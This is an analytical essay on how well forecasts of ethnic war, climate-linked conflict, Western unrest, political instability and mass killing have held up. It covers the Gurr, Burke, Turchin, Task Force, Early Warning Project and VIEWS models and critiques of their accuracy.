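Gurr gave no number, probability or end date. He wrote that the drop in protest "foreshadows a continued decline in armed conflict". A sustained rise in ethnic war would have contradicted this. Some of his regional judgements were more definite. He thought Africa would be the hardest region, and that the wars in Afghanistan and Sudan would probably continue until one side won. He expected international organisations to prevent conflict most effectively in Europe, Latin America and the Middle East, where Western powers had vital interests.

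Cederman, Gleditsch and Wucherpfennig (2016), in *Predicting the Decline of Ethnic Civil War*, asked whether Gurr had been right, and for the right reasons. They counted the ethnic groups fighting in civil conflicts, using the Uppsala threshold of 25 deaths. The number rose until the mid-1990s and then declined until 2013, when their data ended. New conflicts also became rarer, apart from a brief spike in 2011 caused by several groups in the south of Sudan. Gurr's forecast had therefore been right, at least about the direction of change, for the 13 years after he made it.

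To examine the reasons, they compared groups that gained rights or power after 1993 with groups that could have gained them but did not. Joining a power-sharing government lowered a group's estimated risk of a new conflict over ten years by 20 percentage points, and living in a country that became democratic lowered it by 27. The end of discrimination lowered it by 15 points, though this result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Regional autonomy had no clear effect on new conflicts, but it raised by 25 points the chance that an existing conflict would end within two years.

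Governments do not make concessions at random, so the groups that received them may have differed in other ways from those that did not. Cederman and colleagues argue that this probably makes their estimates too low, because governments tend to offer power to the groups most likely to fight. That is plausible for power sharing but less obviously true of democratisation, which may be easier in countries that are already calming down.

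They also turned the debate of the 1990s into a contest between two simple models, both fitted to data from 1946 to 1999. Each model knew how long a group had been at peace or at war. One added whether the group had a share in government, to represent Gurr's view. The other added the calendar year, to represent the pessimists who expected the long rise to continue. The calendar model fitted the past better, with a typical error of 4.5 groups a year against 7.8. For 2000 to 2013, however, its typical error was 13.7 groups, while that of the power-sharing model was only 5.4. (A footnote in the article seems to swap the labels for the earlier period. These figures follow its text.)

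This supports Gurr less than it seems to. The power-sharing model used the actual changes in group status after 1999 and each group's actual years of peace and war, neither of which anyone could have known in 2000. The test shows that conflict fell where the model predicted, given the concessions governments later made, but Gurr had to predict the concessions too. The model used for comparison was also weak, since extending a fifty-year rise will fail badly whenever the trend turns. A persistence forecast, which keeps the number of groups in conflict at its 1999 level, would have been harder to beat.

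Differences between regions are better evidence for Gurr's explanation. In *Blood for Soil*, Cederman (2019) reported that the number of rebelling ethnic groups had increased only in the Middle East. Cederman and colleagues note in *Grievances, Accommodation, and the Decline of Ethnic Violence* that the exclusion of ethnic groups from power had hardly changed there. Conflict rose where accommodation was missing, as Gurr's theory implies, but he had expected the Middle East to be one of the easier regions for outsiders to keep at peace.

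Cederman also warned that the decline could soon reverse, and named Ethiopia, Iran, Pakistan and the Republic of the Congo as the diverse but still relatively peaceful countries most at risk. War began in Ethiopia's Tigray region the next year. In *Conflict Trends in Africa, 1989–2021*, Palik, Obermeier and Rustad (2022) attribute 8,917 of Africa's 19,325 battle deaths in 2021 to Ethiopia's conflicts with the Tigray People's Liberation Front and the Oromo Liberation Army. According to Obermeier (2023), in *Conflict Trends in Africa, 1989–2022*, 2022 was the deadliest year for state-based conflict in Africa since at least 1989. The Tigray war was the main cause of that year's sharp rise in battle deaths worldwide.

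Gurr's forecast has probably not held over the past decade. The headline Uppsala figures do not separate ethnic conflicts from others, but Cederman and colleagues found no clear difference between the trends of ethnic and other civil wars up to 2013, so ethnic war is unlikely to have kept falling while the total rose to a record. Gurr's examples included ceasefires with the Kachin and Mon rebels in Burma (now Myanmar) and a settlement with the Tuareg in Mali. In 2025, Rustad counted five civil conflicts in Myanmar and more than three in Mali.

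He was more perceptive about religion, suggesting that religious movements, including militant Islam, might draw some support away from ethnic movements. By 2021, according to Palik and colleagues, nine African countries had conflicts involving the Islamic State. A forecast about ethnic war can therefore come true while political violence as a whole increases.

### Warming and civil war in Africa

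Burke's group started from a historical correlation: civil war in sub-Saharan Africa had been more common in hotter years. They combined the estimated effect of temperature with climate projections. In its simplest form, the calculation is

change in conflict = effect per degree × projected warming

*The Impact of Climate-Change-Related Disasters on Africa's Economic Growth, Agriculture, and Conflicts* reports a projected increase in armed conflict of about 54% by 2030. This forecast was the most precise of the three because it specified an amount, a region and a date, but it depended entirely on the correlation continuing to hold.

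In 2010 Halvard Buhaug, a researcher at PRIO, challenged the correlation. *The Effects of Temperature on Political Violence* describes four of his objections. The study by Burke's group left out relevant violence in the Sahel, and it counted only conflicts above a high yearly threshold of battle deaths. Its statistical method compared each country only with itself in other years, which discards the large differences between countries. It also covered two decades in which warming and conflict happened to coincide. After 2000, temperatures kept rising but conflict in Africa became less common. Burke's group revised the model and produced further results supporting their finding.

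The most serious problem for a forecast is that warming and conflict coincided. Two decades of data include many country-years but only one long-term rise in temperature, so other changes over the same period could produce a similar correlation. The end of the Cold War, for example, affected many African countries at once.

The number of state-based conflicts in Africa later rose again, from 15 in 2013 to 28 in 2023, according to PRIO figures reported in HumAngle's *Africa At Epicentre Of Global Armed Conflict Surge, PRIO Report Reveals*. Palik and Rustad (2020), in *Conflict Trends in Africa, 1989–2019*, found that battle deaths had stayed relatively low since the early 2000s, even as the number of conflicts reached a record in 2019. HumAngle reports that more than 330,000 people then died in battle in three years.

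PRIO's figures do not show that the 54% increase has arrived early. Burke's group projected the incidence of civil war in sub-Saharan countries, whereas PRIO's figures count separate conflicts, include North Africa and use a much lower threshold of deaths. The starting year also matters, because 2013 came after a decade of relative calm. Temperatures rose both while conflict was falling and after it began to rise, so warming alone cannot explain the change.

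The forecast is precise enough to check against how common civil war is in 2030, but even perfect data would not show whether its theory was right, because the calculation above gives the effect of warming if nothing else changes. If civil war turns out to be 54% more common, the cause may be coups or foreign intervention. If it turns out to be less common, peacekeeping or economic growth may have hidden a real effect of heat.

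The original dispute has narrowed. *Modelling armed conflict risk under climate change with machine learning* reports that researchers still disagree about the causal link but increasingly accept that changes in climate raise the risk of conflict in certain circumstances. Burke and Buhaug both co-wrote *Directions for Research on Climate and Conflict* (Mach, Adger and colleagues, 2020), a joint research agenda.

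Witmer, Linke and colleagues (2017), in *Subnational violent conflict forecasts for sub-Saharan Africa, 2015–65, using climate-sensitive models*, tried to identify those circumstances. They divided 42 countries into 2,062 squares, each one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude, and counted violent events in every square and month from 1980 to 2012. The counts include riots, protests and attacks on civilians as well as battles. In outline, the model is

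log(expected events) = country level + 0.10 × temperature + 0.82 × log(population) + 0.34 × political rights + other terms

Because the left side is a logarithm, each term multiplies the expected number of events. A six-month period one standard deviation hotter than usual raises that number by 11%, a one-point loss of freedom on a seven-point scale of political rights raises it by 40%, and a doubling of population raises it by 76%. Rainfall made no detectable difference, so the final model leaves it out.

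Witmer and colleagues then projected violence under five scenarios, with 200 simulations of each:

| Scenario | Population growth | Political rights | Emissions | Projected violence to 2065 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Low | Improve | Low | Declines |
| Middle of the road | Medium | Unchanged | Moderate | Rises moderately |
| Pessimistic | High | Decline | High | Triples |
| Inequality | High | Unchanged | Moderate | Rises strongly |
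| Contrasting growths | Low | Improve | High | Stable or declining |

Politics affects these projections far more than temperature does. With low population growth and improving rights, projected violence stays low even if emissions are high. Witmer and colleagues contrast this with Burke's group, who had found no effect of democracy on the risk of conflict. But the method Witmer and colleagues use limits the effect warming can have. To allow for the possibility that societies adapt, it measures temperature against the previous 30 years in the same place. A region that warms steadily for half a century is therefore never very far above its recent average, however hot it becomes.

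The projections also assumed that the volume of nonviolent news would keep growing as it had since about 1995. The model controls for this volume because violent events enter the data mainly through media reports. A doubling of coverage raises the expected number of recorded events by about 30%, so some of the projected violence reflects better reporting.

These forecasts are hard to score after only a decade. A tripling over 50 years means growth of 2.2% a year, or about 25% in the first ten years, which a single large war can obscure. The same database recorded 1,709 battles in sub-Saharan Africa in 2000 and 3,969 in 2019, according to *Modeling analysis of armed conflict risk in sub-Saharan Africa, 2000–2019*. That growth of about 4.5% a year is faster than in the pessimistic scenario, but the count covers only battles, mostly predates the forecast period, and partly reflects better reporting.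 The increase in African conflicts and deaths since 2015 is evidence against the optimistic path but not against the model, because that path assumed improving political rights, and Cederman observed in 2019 that the commitment to power sharing was slipping in sub-Saharan Africa.

The maps could more easily turn out wrong than the totals. They show violence rising in Sudan, Ethiopia and Angola by 2056–2065 in all five scenarios, and Sudan and Ethiopia have already had devastating wars. They show violence falling in South Sudan even in the pessimistic scenario. South Sudan was already in a civil war when the article appeared, but the data stopped in 2012, a year after the country became independent. Witmer and colleagues acknowledge that this forecast is probably due to having so few observations of a new state.

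A fairer test would run the model on the actual population, political rights and temperatures of 2015 to 2025 and compare its output with the events of those years. This would test whether the model correctly relates these inputs to violence, but not whether anyone can predict the inputs.

### Turchin's forecast of unrest in the West

*The Science behind My Forecast for 2020* (Turchin, 2020) describes how the forecast came about. Turchin had applied a theory of historical crises to earlier societies, and audiences kept asking where the United States stood in the cycle, so he began collecting American data in about 2006. When *Nature* asked scientists in early 2010 what they expected in the next decade, he answered that the United States and Western Europe were "likely" to see "growing instability". *Nature* had room for only a short text, and he published the model in detail in 2013.

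Jack Goldstone developed structural-demographic theory to explain revolutions and rebellions such as the English Civil War. In this theory, political upheavals resemble earthquakes in that pressure builds slowly and measurably, but the trigger that releases it, such as a police killing, may be impossible to predict. The pressure comes from falling living standards, too many members of the elite competing for too few positions, and a weakening state.

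Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, set out how the model combines these pressures into a single number, the Political Stress Indicator (Ψ):

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

The first factor is mass mobilisation potential:

MMP = (1 / relative wage) × urban share of the population × share aged 20 to 29

The relative wage is the typical worker's wage divided by GDP per person. It falls when wages grow more slowly than GDP per person. The other two terms reflect the idea that young people in cities are the easiest to mobilise.

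Elite mobilisation potential is

EMP = (1 / relative elite income) × (elite share of the population / government employees per person)

The first part rises when average elite income falls relative to GDP per person. The second represents competition for public office, assuming that the number of posts grows with the government workforce.

State fiscal distress is

SFD = (national debt / GDP) × share of people who distrust the government

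For the United States, distrust is the share of people who told the Pew Research Center that they trust the government in Washington only some of the time or never. The indicator starts in 1958, when that survey began.

Because the factors multiply, moderate changes in each can produce a large change in the indicator. Suppose relative wages fall by a fifth, which raises MMP by 25%. Suppose also that debt grows from 60% to 90% of GDP and distrust from 60% to 75%, which together raise SFD by 88%. If EMP rises by 20%, the indicator reaches 2.8 times its earlier level.

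The model does not count the elite directly. It calculates the elite share e from the relative wage w:

de/dt = μ₀ (w₀ − w) / w

Here w₀ is the wage at which the elite neither grows nor shrinks, and μ₀ sets how fast its size changes. When wages fall below w₀, employers and investors keep more of what the economy produces, and more people rise into the elite. Income per elite member is whatever workers do not receive, divided by the number of elite members. A single data series, the relative wage, determines most of MMP and EMP, so the indicator contains less independent evidence than three separately measured factors would.

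Ψ also has no natural scale. The formula does not link its values to a number of riots or a probability of crisis, so a rising curve implies that instability is growing, but not by how much.

For their retrospective, Turchin and Korotayev used 1946 to 2018 data on the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Spain from the Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive, which counts events from news sources. They chose anti-government demonstrations (peaceful gatherings of at least 100 people) and riots (violent clashes involving more than 100). They left out revolutions, purges and major government crises because these were too rare in Western democracies to show a trend.

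Demonstrations and riots rose in all five countries after 2010. In the United States, both increased about tenfold from a very low level. Riots had dominated the American wave of the late 1960s, but after 2010 peaceful demonstrations were five times as frequent as riots. In Britain, riots were about twice as common as demonstrations in the early 1980s, but demonstrations were much more common in the 2010s.

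Turchin and Korotayev conclude that the forecast was accurate. They stress that it went against the existing trend, since violent unrest had been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country. Turchin's forecast therefore did better than a persistence forecast, which would have predicted continued calm.

Turchin might also have beaten it by assuming that unusually low levels of unrest tend to return to average. But that rule would also have predicted a rise in the United States in 1980, 1990 and 2000, and unrest there stayed low until 2010. He deserves some credit for the timing, although one decade cannot show how much of it was luck.

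Turchin and Korotayev themselves note that cases in the modern world are not truly independent, so the five countries provide fewer than five separate tests. The financial crisis, austerity and the spread of social media reached all of them at about the same time, and a common shock could have produced the same pattern without any of the pressures in the theory. Only the United States had a full model before the decade's outcome was largely known, so the forecast for most of Western Europe rested on judgement. A group that included Korotayev published a model for Britain in 2017, and France, Italy and Spain still had none in 2020.

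A stricter test would include countries where the model predicted calm. If unrest rose just as much in those countries, the indicator would be useless, however well the model fits the American data. The historical evidence has a similar gap. Turchin and Korotayev list about twenty studies that support the theory, but nearly all of them concern societies that had a crisis, so they cannot show how often pressure built up without one.

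The model's account of earlier American unrest is also incomplete. The largest wave between 1958 and 2010 came in the late 1960s. Turchin and Korotayev associate that peak with a separate 50-year cycle, which is not part of the theory or the indicator. They expected this cycle to peak again around 2020, but left it out of the assessment to keep the forecast as it was in 2010. If the cycle is real, it could account for much of the rise in unrest after 2010, and the forecast's success would be weaker evidence for the role of wages, elites and debt.

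It is also unclear how well the archive measures unrest. A reader of Turchin's (2020) blog post about the forecast asked why the American series was flat around 2003, when huge crowds marched against the Iraq war. One possible reason is that the archive counts events, not participants, so many small protests outweigh a few enormous ones. Growing online news coverage could also raise the count. Turchin and Korotayev compared the archive with a separate American database and found similar broad trends, but the comparison ends in 2010, just before the increase they wanted to measure.

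Finally, Turchin helped choose the measures and judge the result ten years after the forecast, which had specified neither the measures nor how to judge them. This problem is smaller because the data and code are public, and Turchin reports that almost all the indicators of instability examined went up. But the forecast said "likely" without giving a probability, and "growing instability" would have fitted anything from more frequent marches to civil war. A continued decline in unrest would have contradicted the forecast, but few other outcomes would have.

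The data ended before the events of 2020, but Turchin and Korotayev added a postscript in which they expected the Floyd protests to extend the rising trend and warned that turbulence might continue for years. A crowd stormed the US Capitol in January 2021, and gunmen made two attempts on Donald Trump's life in 2024. These events fit the warning, but they aren't the same kind of evidence as yearly counts of riots and demonstrations. The warning was also hard to contradict. Turchin wrote during the protests that the unrest could "subside tomorrow, or escalate", and the postscript gives a median length of 10 to 15 years for past periods of instability. Counted from 2011, such a period would end between 2021 and 2026, so for most of the years since the postscript, either continued unrest or a return to calm would have been compatible with the theory.

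## Country risk models two years ahead: claimed and realised accuracy

Gurr and Goldstone also worked together on forecasts that are much easier to check. Both helped build a model for the Political Instability Task Force, with funding from the Central Intelligence Agency. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues ranked the world's countries by their risk of a political crisis two years later. They reported an accuracy of over 80%, and a test on the years 1995 to 2004 seemed to confirm it, but the model did far worse on the crises of the following decade.

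### What counts as instability

The model covers civil war, "adverse regime change", and genocide or "politicide". A civil war counts if it kills at least 1,000 people in total and at least 100 a year, so many conflicts above Uppsala's threshold of 25 deaths are too small to qualify. An adverse regime change is a sudden collapse of the state's central institutions, or their replacement by a more radical or less democratic regime. Most cases are sharp moves towards autocracy, defined as a fall of at least six points within three years on the 21-point Polity scale, a standard measure of democracy. The Cuban revolution of 1959 and the break-up of Yugoslavia also count, but a peaceful transition to democracy does not. In a genocide or politicide, a state tries to destroy an ethnic or political group.

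These events often occur together, so Goldstone and colleagues counted any that overlapped or followed one another within five years as one episode. This gave 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003 in countries with more than 500,000 people. An episode began in 1.9% of country-years.

The model forecasts only onsets and leaves out countries already in crisis, so its task is harder than that of the 2050 projection.

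### Three stable countries for every crisis

Because crises are rare, the researchers borrowed a method from medicine for comparing patients who have an uncommon disease with similar people who do not. For each onset they drew three stable countries at random from the same region and year. If an African country fell into crisis in 1969, for example, they chose three African countries that had been stable from at least 1965 to 1971 and compared all four as they were in 1967. After dropping new states and other cases without reliable earlier data, they had 117 onsets and 351 stable cases. They repeated the draw three times to check that the results did not depend on which stable countries were drawn.

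The model gives each country a score, s, which is a weighted sum of its characteristics. Within a group of four countries, the probability that country 1 is the one heading for a crisis is

P(1) = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃ + e^s₄)

The researchers chose the weights that best picked out the real crisis in each group. They matched each group by region and year, so the weights cannot simply reflect Africa having more crises than Europe.

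Only four characteristics remained in the final model. The table shows how much each multiplies the odds of a crisis two years later. The multipliers for the four regime types are relative to a full autocracy.

| Condition | Odds multiplied by | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | 37 | 14 to 101 |
| Partial autocracy | 6.4 | 2.5 to 16 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | 6.2 | 2.2 to 18 |
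| Full democracy | 2.7 | 0.7 to 10 |
| Infant mortality at the 75th percentile instead of the 25th | 6.6 | 2.9 to 15 |
| Armed conflict in four or more neighbouring countries | 22 | 3.4 to 142 |
| Severe state discrimination against a minority | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.5 |

A partial democracy chooses its leader in competitive elections, but either the elections are not fully free and fair or political participation is not fully open. Factionalism means polarised blocs pursue narrow interests and refuse to compromise, as in Venezuela in the early 2000s or Thailand before the coup of 2006. If exactly one country in a group of four is in crisis, and the group consists of a partial democracy with factionalism and three full autocracies that are otherwise identical to it, the formula gives the partial democracy a 92% chance of being the country in crisis.

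The political scientist James Vreeland objected that Polity's coders consider low-level violence, such as voter intimidation, when they identify factionalism, so the model might be using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of violence and protest, and the effect of factionalism did not change. That answers Vreeland's objection fairly well, but it does not rule out hindsight bias. A coder who knows that a country later collapsed may be more likely to describe its earlier politics as factional.

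A single simple model was enough, though the team had expected to need a complicated one with a different version for each kind of crisis. Adding measures of inequality, ethnic diversity or oil wealth did not improve it, and neural networks did no better. The new model classified 82% of onsets correctly, compared with about 71% for a model using Fearon and Laitin's variables on the same data. Goldstone and colleagues concluded that political institutions matter more for instability than economic conditions, demography or geography.

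### What 80% accuracy means

The researchers got the 80% figure by setting a cut-off on the model's score that made the rates of missed onsets and false alarms about equal. With that cut-off, the model correctly identified 80% of the onsets and 82% of the stable cases. But onsets made up a quarter of the matched sample, compared with 1.9% of cases in the real world. In the sample, about 59% of the countries above the cut-off went on to have a crisis. With the same error rates and the real frequency of crises, only about 8% would.

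The matched sample also left out difficult cases. It included stable countries only if they had no crisis for several years before and after, which excluded countries that had just recovered from a crisis or were about to have one.

The test on 1995 to 2004 corrected both problems by covering every eligible country. For the 1995 forecast, the team estimated the weights from data up to 1994 and applied them to each country's situation in 1993. They then added the events of 1995, re-estimated the weights and forecast 1996 from the situation in 1994, and so on through 2004. The "two-year lead" is the age of the information about each country. Since the 1996 forecast used the events of 1995, nobody could have issued it before the end of 1995.

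Each year they counted the riskiest fifth of countries as predicted crises:

| | Crisis two years later | No crisis | Share with a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest fifth | 18 | 233 | 7.2% |
| Other countries | 3 | 992 | 0.3% |

The riskiest fifth contained 18 of the 21 onsets, or 86%, and the riskiest tenth contained 14. The hits included Albania, Niger and Zambia in 1996 and Iran and Yemen in 2004. One of the three misses was the ethnic war that began in Thailand in 2004.

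A crisis was more than twenty times as likely in the riskiest fifth of countries as elsewhere, which is an impressive ranking, but 13 of every 14 warnings were false alarms. The article also reports that the model classified 81% of stable cases correctly. This means very little, because a forecaster who flagged a fifth of all countries at random would classify about 80% of the stable ones correctly.

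Some of the countries counted as false alarms had crises later. The riskiest tenth had 14 onsets in about 125 country-years, a risk of 11% a year. A country that stayed in that group would have a cumulative risk of about 45% over five years and 70% over ten. Goldstone and colleagues found nearly the same figures with a separate method, following countries after they first entered the riskiest tenth. The model was much better at identifying which countries would have a crisis within a decade than at predicting the year. With data four years old instead of two, accuracy in the matched sample fell only to 75%.

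The test was only partly out of sample, though. The researchers re-estimated the weights using only earlier data, but they had chosen the four characteristics after looking at all the data up to 2003, which included 17 of the 21 onsets. The model placed three of the other four onsets in the riskiest fifth, but four cases are too few to judge its accuracy with much confidence.

### The following decade

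Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, repeated the exercise for 2005 to 2014. The fifth of countries ranked riskiest had only 6 of the 17 onsets, or 35%. If about as many countries were eligible as before, a crisis followed roughly one warning in 40.

Both fractions come from small numbers of events. By the Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate confidence intervals for small samples, the 95% interval is 65% to 95% for the first decade and 17% to 59% for the second. These intervals do not overlap. If the model had been equally good in both decades, a gap this large would arise by chance only about twice in a thousand times. On the other hand, the second result is hard to distinguish from guessing. Someone who picked a fifth of the countries at random would catch at least six of 17 onsets about 11% of the time. (These calculations treat onsets as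 independent, which is not quite true when unrest spreads from one country to another.)

Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings do not account for the whole decline. The uprisings are an obvious candidate because they took place in autocracies, and the model treats full autocracy as the safest type of regime. But the model missed 11 onsets, and the main uprisings were in only six countries: Tunisia, Egypt, Libya, Yemen, Syria and Bahrain. Even if all six had been misses and were removed, the model would have caught 6 of the remaining 11 onsets, or 55%, still well below 86%.

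Bowlsby and colleagues also found that the model's accuracy had varied considerably from decade to decade and happened to peak in 1995 to 2004, the period Goldstone and colleagues used for their test. Part of the later decline was therefore probably a return to normal after an unusually good decade. Goldstone and colleagues also knew about most of that decade's crises when they chose the variables, which would have added to the decline. Across both decades, the riskiest fifth contained 24 of 38 onsets, or 63%, which may be a better guide to such a model's long-run performance than either decade alone.

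The US government funded the model and might have acted on its forecasts, so successful prevention could have made the model look less accurate. That could explain why fewer of the flagged countries had crises, but not why the number of crises in countries ranked as safer rose from three to eleven.

Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. When they estimated the model on the later decade alone, none of its core variables was statistically significant. With 17 onsets, they could easily have missed a moderate effect, but they should have detected one as large as that reported for factionalism. This weakens the 2010 article's broader claim that political institutions are the main source of instability, because the article based that claim on the model's predictive success, and a variable can predict well for a decade or two without being a lasting cause.

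The re-test also covered two other models, with mixed results. One was an attempt by Erica Chenoweth, a co-author of the re-test, and Jay Ulfelder, a co-author of the 2010 article, to predict mass nonviolent uprisings from structural conditions. Their forecasts for 2011 and 2012 had already given "mixed results", according to the abstract in a Princeton University bibliography, and they suggested paying more attention to what activists do and less to structure.

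The other model was a simplified version of the Hegre model behind the 2050 projection. Bowlsby and colleagues describe "similar issues" with it, but its AUC rose while the Task Force model's performance declined. The two results are compatible because the Hegre model is also scored on conflicts that continue. As wars become longer or more concentrated in the same countries, a model that includes data on current conflicts can rank countries better, even if it becomes no better at predicting new wars.

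### Statistical significance and false alarms

Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) had warned about this kind of research before the re-test, in *The perils of policy by p-value*. They examined two of the most influential statistical models of civil war, one by Fearon and Laitin and one by the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler. Both models contain many statistically significant variables and had influenced policy, but they identified very few of the wars that broke out.

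A statistically significant result can be almost useless for prediction. Suppose a condition doubles a country's yearly risk of civil war from 1% to 2%. With several thousand country-years of data, a researcher can be confident that the effect is real, but 98 of every 100 countries with that condition will have no new war in a given year.

The number of wars a model "predicts" also depends heavily on the probability threshold chosen. Ward and colleagues later ran the Fearon and Laitin model forward to 2000–2009. In an early draft, they counted only two of 33 onsets with a probability above 50%, both in Nigeria. But a well-calibrated model of such a rare event should hardly ever give a country a 50% chance in one year, so this test makes the models look worse than they are. *Prediction and cross validation* (Kindel 2016) tested both models on withheld parts of their original data and found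 an AUC of 0.81 for Collier and Hoeffler and 0.74 for Fearon and Laitin. Both models ranked countries reasonably well, but their probabilities were too low to pick out individual wars.

### Machine learning and leakage

In the following years, several studies reported that machine learning predicted civil war far better than older methods, in some cases almost perfectly. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) checked these claims in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. Of the 124 papers they started from, they kept the 12 papers that predicted civil war, tested their own models on separate data, and published complete code and data. Four of the 12 claimed that complex models clearly outperformed logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. Those four papers, all published in leading political science journals, contained serious errors.

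The errors were forms of data leakage, which means developing a model with information that would not be available for a real forecast. In three of the papers, the leakage came from the way missing data were filled in. Researchers often fill gaps, such as a country's unknown income in a given year, with estimates based on the rest of the dataset. One team filled the gaps in the training and test data together, so the estimates could carry information from the test data into the model. Two other teams reused the resulting dataset. The fourth paper used variables that were close substitutes for civil war itself.

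After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The errors could be found only by examining the code and data. The result fits the Task Force's earlier finding that neural networks did not improve on a four-variable formula.

Their list of forms of leakage also includes using the test data to help choose variables, a kind of second-order overfitting. Kindel warns that this can drastically inflate a model's AUC. The effect was probably smaller in the Task Force's test than in the machine-learning papers, because a simple formula is less able to fit accidental patterns.

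Small test samples make accuracy estimates unreliable even without leakage. Nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. One of them, by Robert Blair and Nicholas Sambanis, reported an AUC of 0.85 for a model of civil war onset, but its test data contained only 11 onsets. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95, which runs from modest to excellent, and found that the model was not significantly better than the alternatives it was meant to outperform. *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict* (Beger, Morgan and Ward, 2021) had already reported several important mistakes in the same study.

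### Forecasts since 2014

The best-documented country forecasts since 2014 are about mass killing, a narrower outcome than the Task Force's instability. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College have ranked countries by risk every year since then. Their Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) defines a mass killing as one in which armed groups deliberately kill at least 1,000 civilians of a particular group in their own country within a year. The model is a logistic regression on more than 30 variables that reduces the weight of those that add little, or drops them. The project tries to avoid variables that coders might have judged with hindsight, a problem that may affect the factionalism variable.

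In tests on later data, about two in three countries that experienced a new mass killing had ranked in the top 30 of 168. Those 30 are 18% of the countries, close to the Task Force's riskiest fifth, and the hit rate is near the 63% that the Task Force model achieved over its two decades. However, these were out-of-sample tests on past events and did not score the published rankings.

*A new project wants to forecast mass killings before they happen* (2015), an article by the project's own researchers on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, reports that early published forecasts had ranked Egypt, Nigeria and South Sudan among the highest-risk countries before state-led mass killings began there. The researchers added that there were too few cases to judge the forecasts with much confidence. With one or two new mass killings a year, it takes more than a decade to collect 20 cases.

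The probabilities are low even at the top of the list. Only Chad, Sudan, Burma and Pakistan had a risk above 10% for 2024–25. In the next edition, published in December 2025, the fourth-ranked country had a risk of 7.5%, according to The Wire's *India among top countries at risk of mass atrocities*. Several of the highest-ranked countries already have mass killings under way. For these countries, the forecast is the risk of an additional mass killing, with a different perpetrator or group of victims.

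The total risk the model predicts may also be too low. According to the Early Warning Project, about 1.4% of countries have a new mass killing in any given year. That implies about 2.8% over two years, but the model's average risk over two years is 1.6%. The ranking could still be sound, as it was for the 2050 projection, but anyone using the model's probabilities to estimate how many mass killings to prepare for would expect too few.

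Low probabilities also make it hard to say when such a forecast has failed. Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015) discusses forecasts of irregular changes of leader, such as coups, for the first half of 2015. Houthi rebels forced Yemen's president to resign that January, though he later withdrew the resignation, and Yemen was not among the seven countries listed as most at risk. Burkina Faso topped the list at 5.8%, and the seven probabilities add up to only 0.3 expected events. The most likely outcome was no irregular change in any of the seven, so one event elsewhere is weak evidence against the model.

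## Monthly early-warning systems and prediction contests

Yearly country models forecast so few events that judging them can take a decade. Monthly systems can be judged sooner because every month brings new outcomes. The best-documented public system is VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System. Researchers at Uppsala University and PRIO have run it since 2018 under Håvard Hegre, who also led the projection to 2050. According to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), the British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS forecasts, though users rarely tell the researchers how.

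Each month, VIEWS publishes forecasts for each of the next 36 months. At first it covered only Africa and gave the probability that violence would occur. Its *Forecasting fatalities* (2022) introduced a model that predicts the number of deaths instead. The country forecasts now cover the whole world, and forecasts for smaller areas cover Africa and the Middle East.

### How VIEWS makes a forecast

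The system starts from event data, which record the date, place and death toll of each violent event. Uppsala releases its final figures only once a year, too late for a monthly forecast. The system therefore uses provisional "candidate" events, which Uppsala releases every month under looser rules (Hegre, Allansson and colleagues 2019, *ViEWS*). The forecasts cover countries and square cells half a degree wide, about 55 kilometres at the equator. There are separate forecasts for state-based conflict, fighting between non-state groups and violence against civilians.

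No single model produces the forecast. Hegre, Bell and colleagues (2021), in *ViEWS2020*, describe an ensemble of 16 models for countries. Some look at one subject, such as past violence, political institutions, protests, or recent coups and elections, and others use all the data at once. Most are random forests, which average the results of many decision trees, each grown from a different sample of the data. The ensemble's probability is a weighted average of the models' probabilities:

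P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₆p₁₆

The weights add up to 1, and a model gets more weight if it helped predict a recent period that the researchers had kept out of the fitting. Weighting did not improve the forecasts for grid cells, so there the system takes a plain average of 12 models.

The 2050 projection moves forward one year at a time, but most of the VIEWS models forecast the target month directly. To forecast six months ahead, the researchers pair each month's data with the outcome six months later and fit the model to those pairs. They do the same for every horizon from one month to 36, so each horizon has its own version of every model and its own weights. The drawback is that the long-range versions are fitted to older conditions. If the data end in December 2015, a 36-month model can't be fitted to conditions after December 2012, because the outcomes 36 months later are not yet known.

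Fitting the ensemble separately for each horizon shows which information matters at each one. One and six months ahead, the ensemble depended most on a detailed model of past violence and on a model that used all the data. At 36 months, it depended most on a model built on World Bank indicators such as poverty and health, the same kind of slow-moving conditions that the 2050 projection relies on.

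### How the published forecasts did

By December 2019, VIEWS had published 18 monthly sets of forecasts. To check them, Hegre and colleagues used the AUC and a stricter measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of warnings that turn out to be right, and recall is the share of conflicts that were warned about. The area averages precision over all levels of recall. Correct forecasts of peace in places like Botswana don't count toward it, and random guessing scores about the base rate.

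The published forecasts were roughly as accurate as in earlier out-of-sample tests on 2015–2017, for both countries and grid cells and at every horizon the researchers could check. This was a better result than the Task Force model's, but the test was also easier. It came immediately after the model was built, which left little time for the causes of conflict to change. It also covered only half of the 36-month forecast horizon. The researchers could score forecasts one month ahead in all 18 sets, but forecasts 18 months ahead in only one, so the figure for that horizon is based on a single month.

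In a separate test on 2016–2018, the original system had consistently overestimated the chance that conflicts would continue, as in Sudan in 2017 and 2018, and underestimated the risk in countries that had been peaceful, such as Eritrea. Its probabilities were also too moderate, rarely above 75% or below 5%. The revised ensemble's forecasts were more extreme, clustering around 2% for months without conflict and around 90% for months with conflict.

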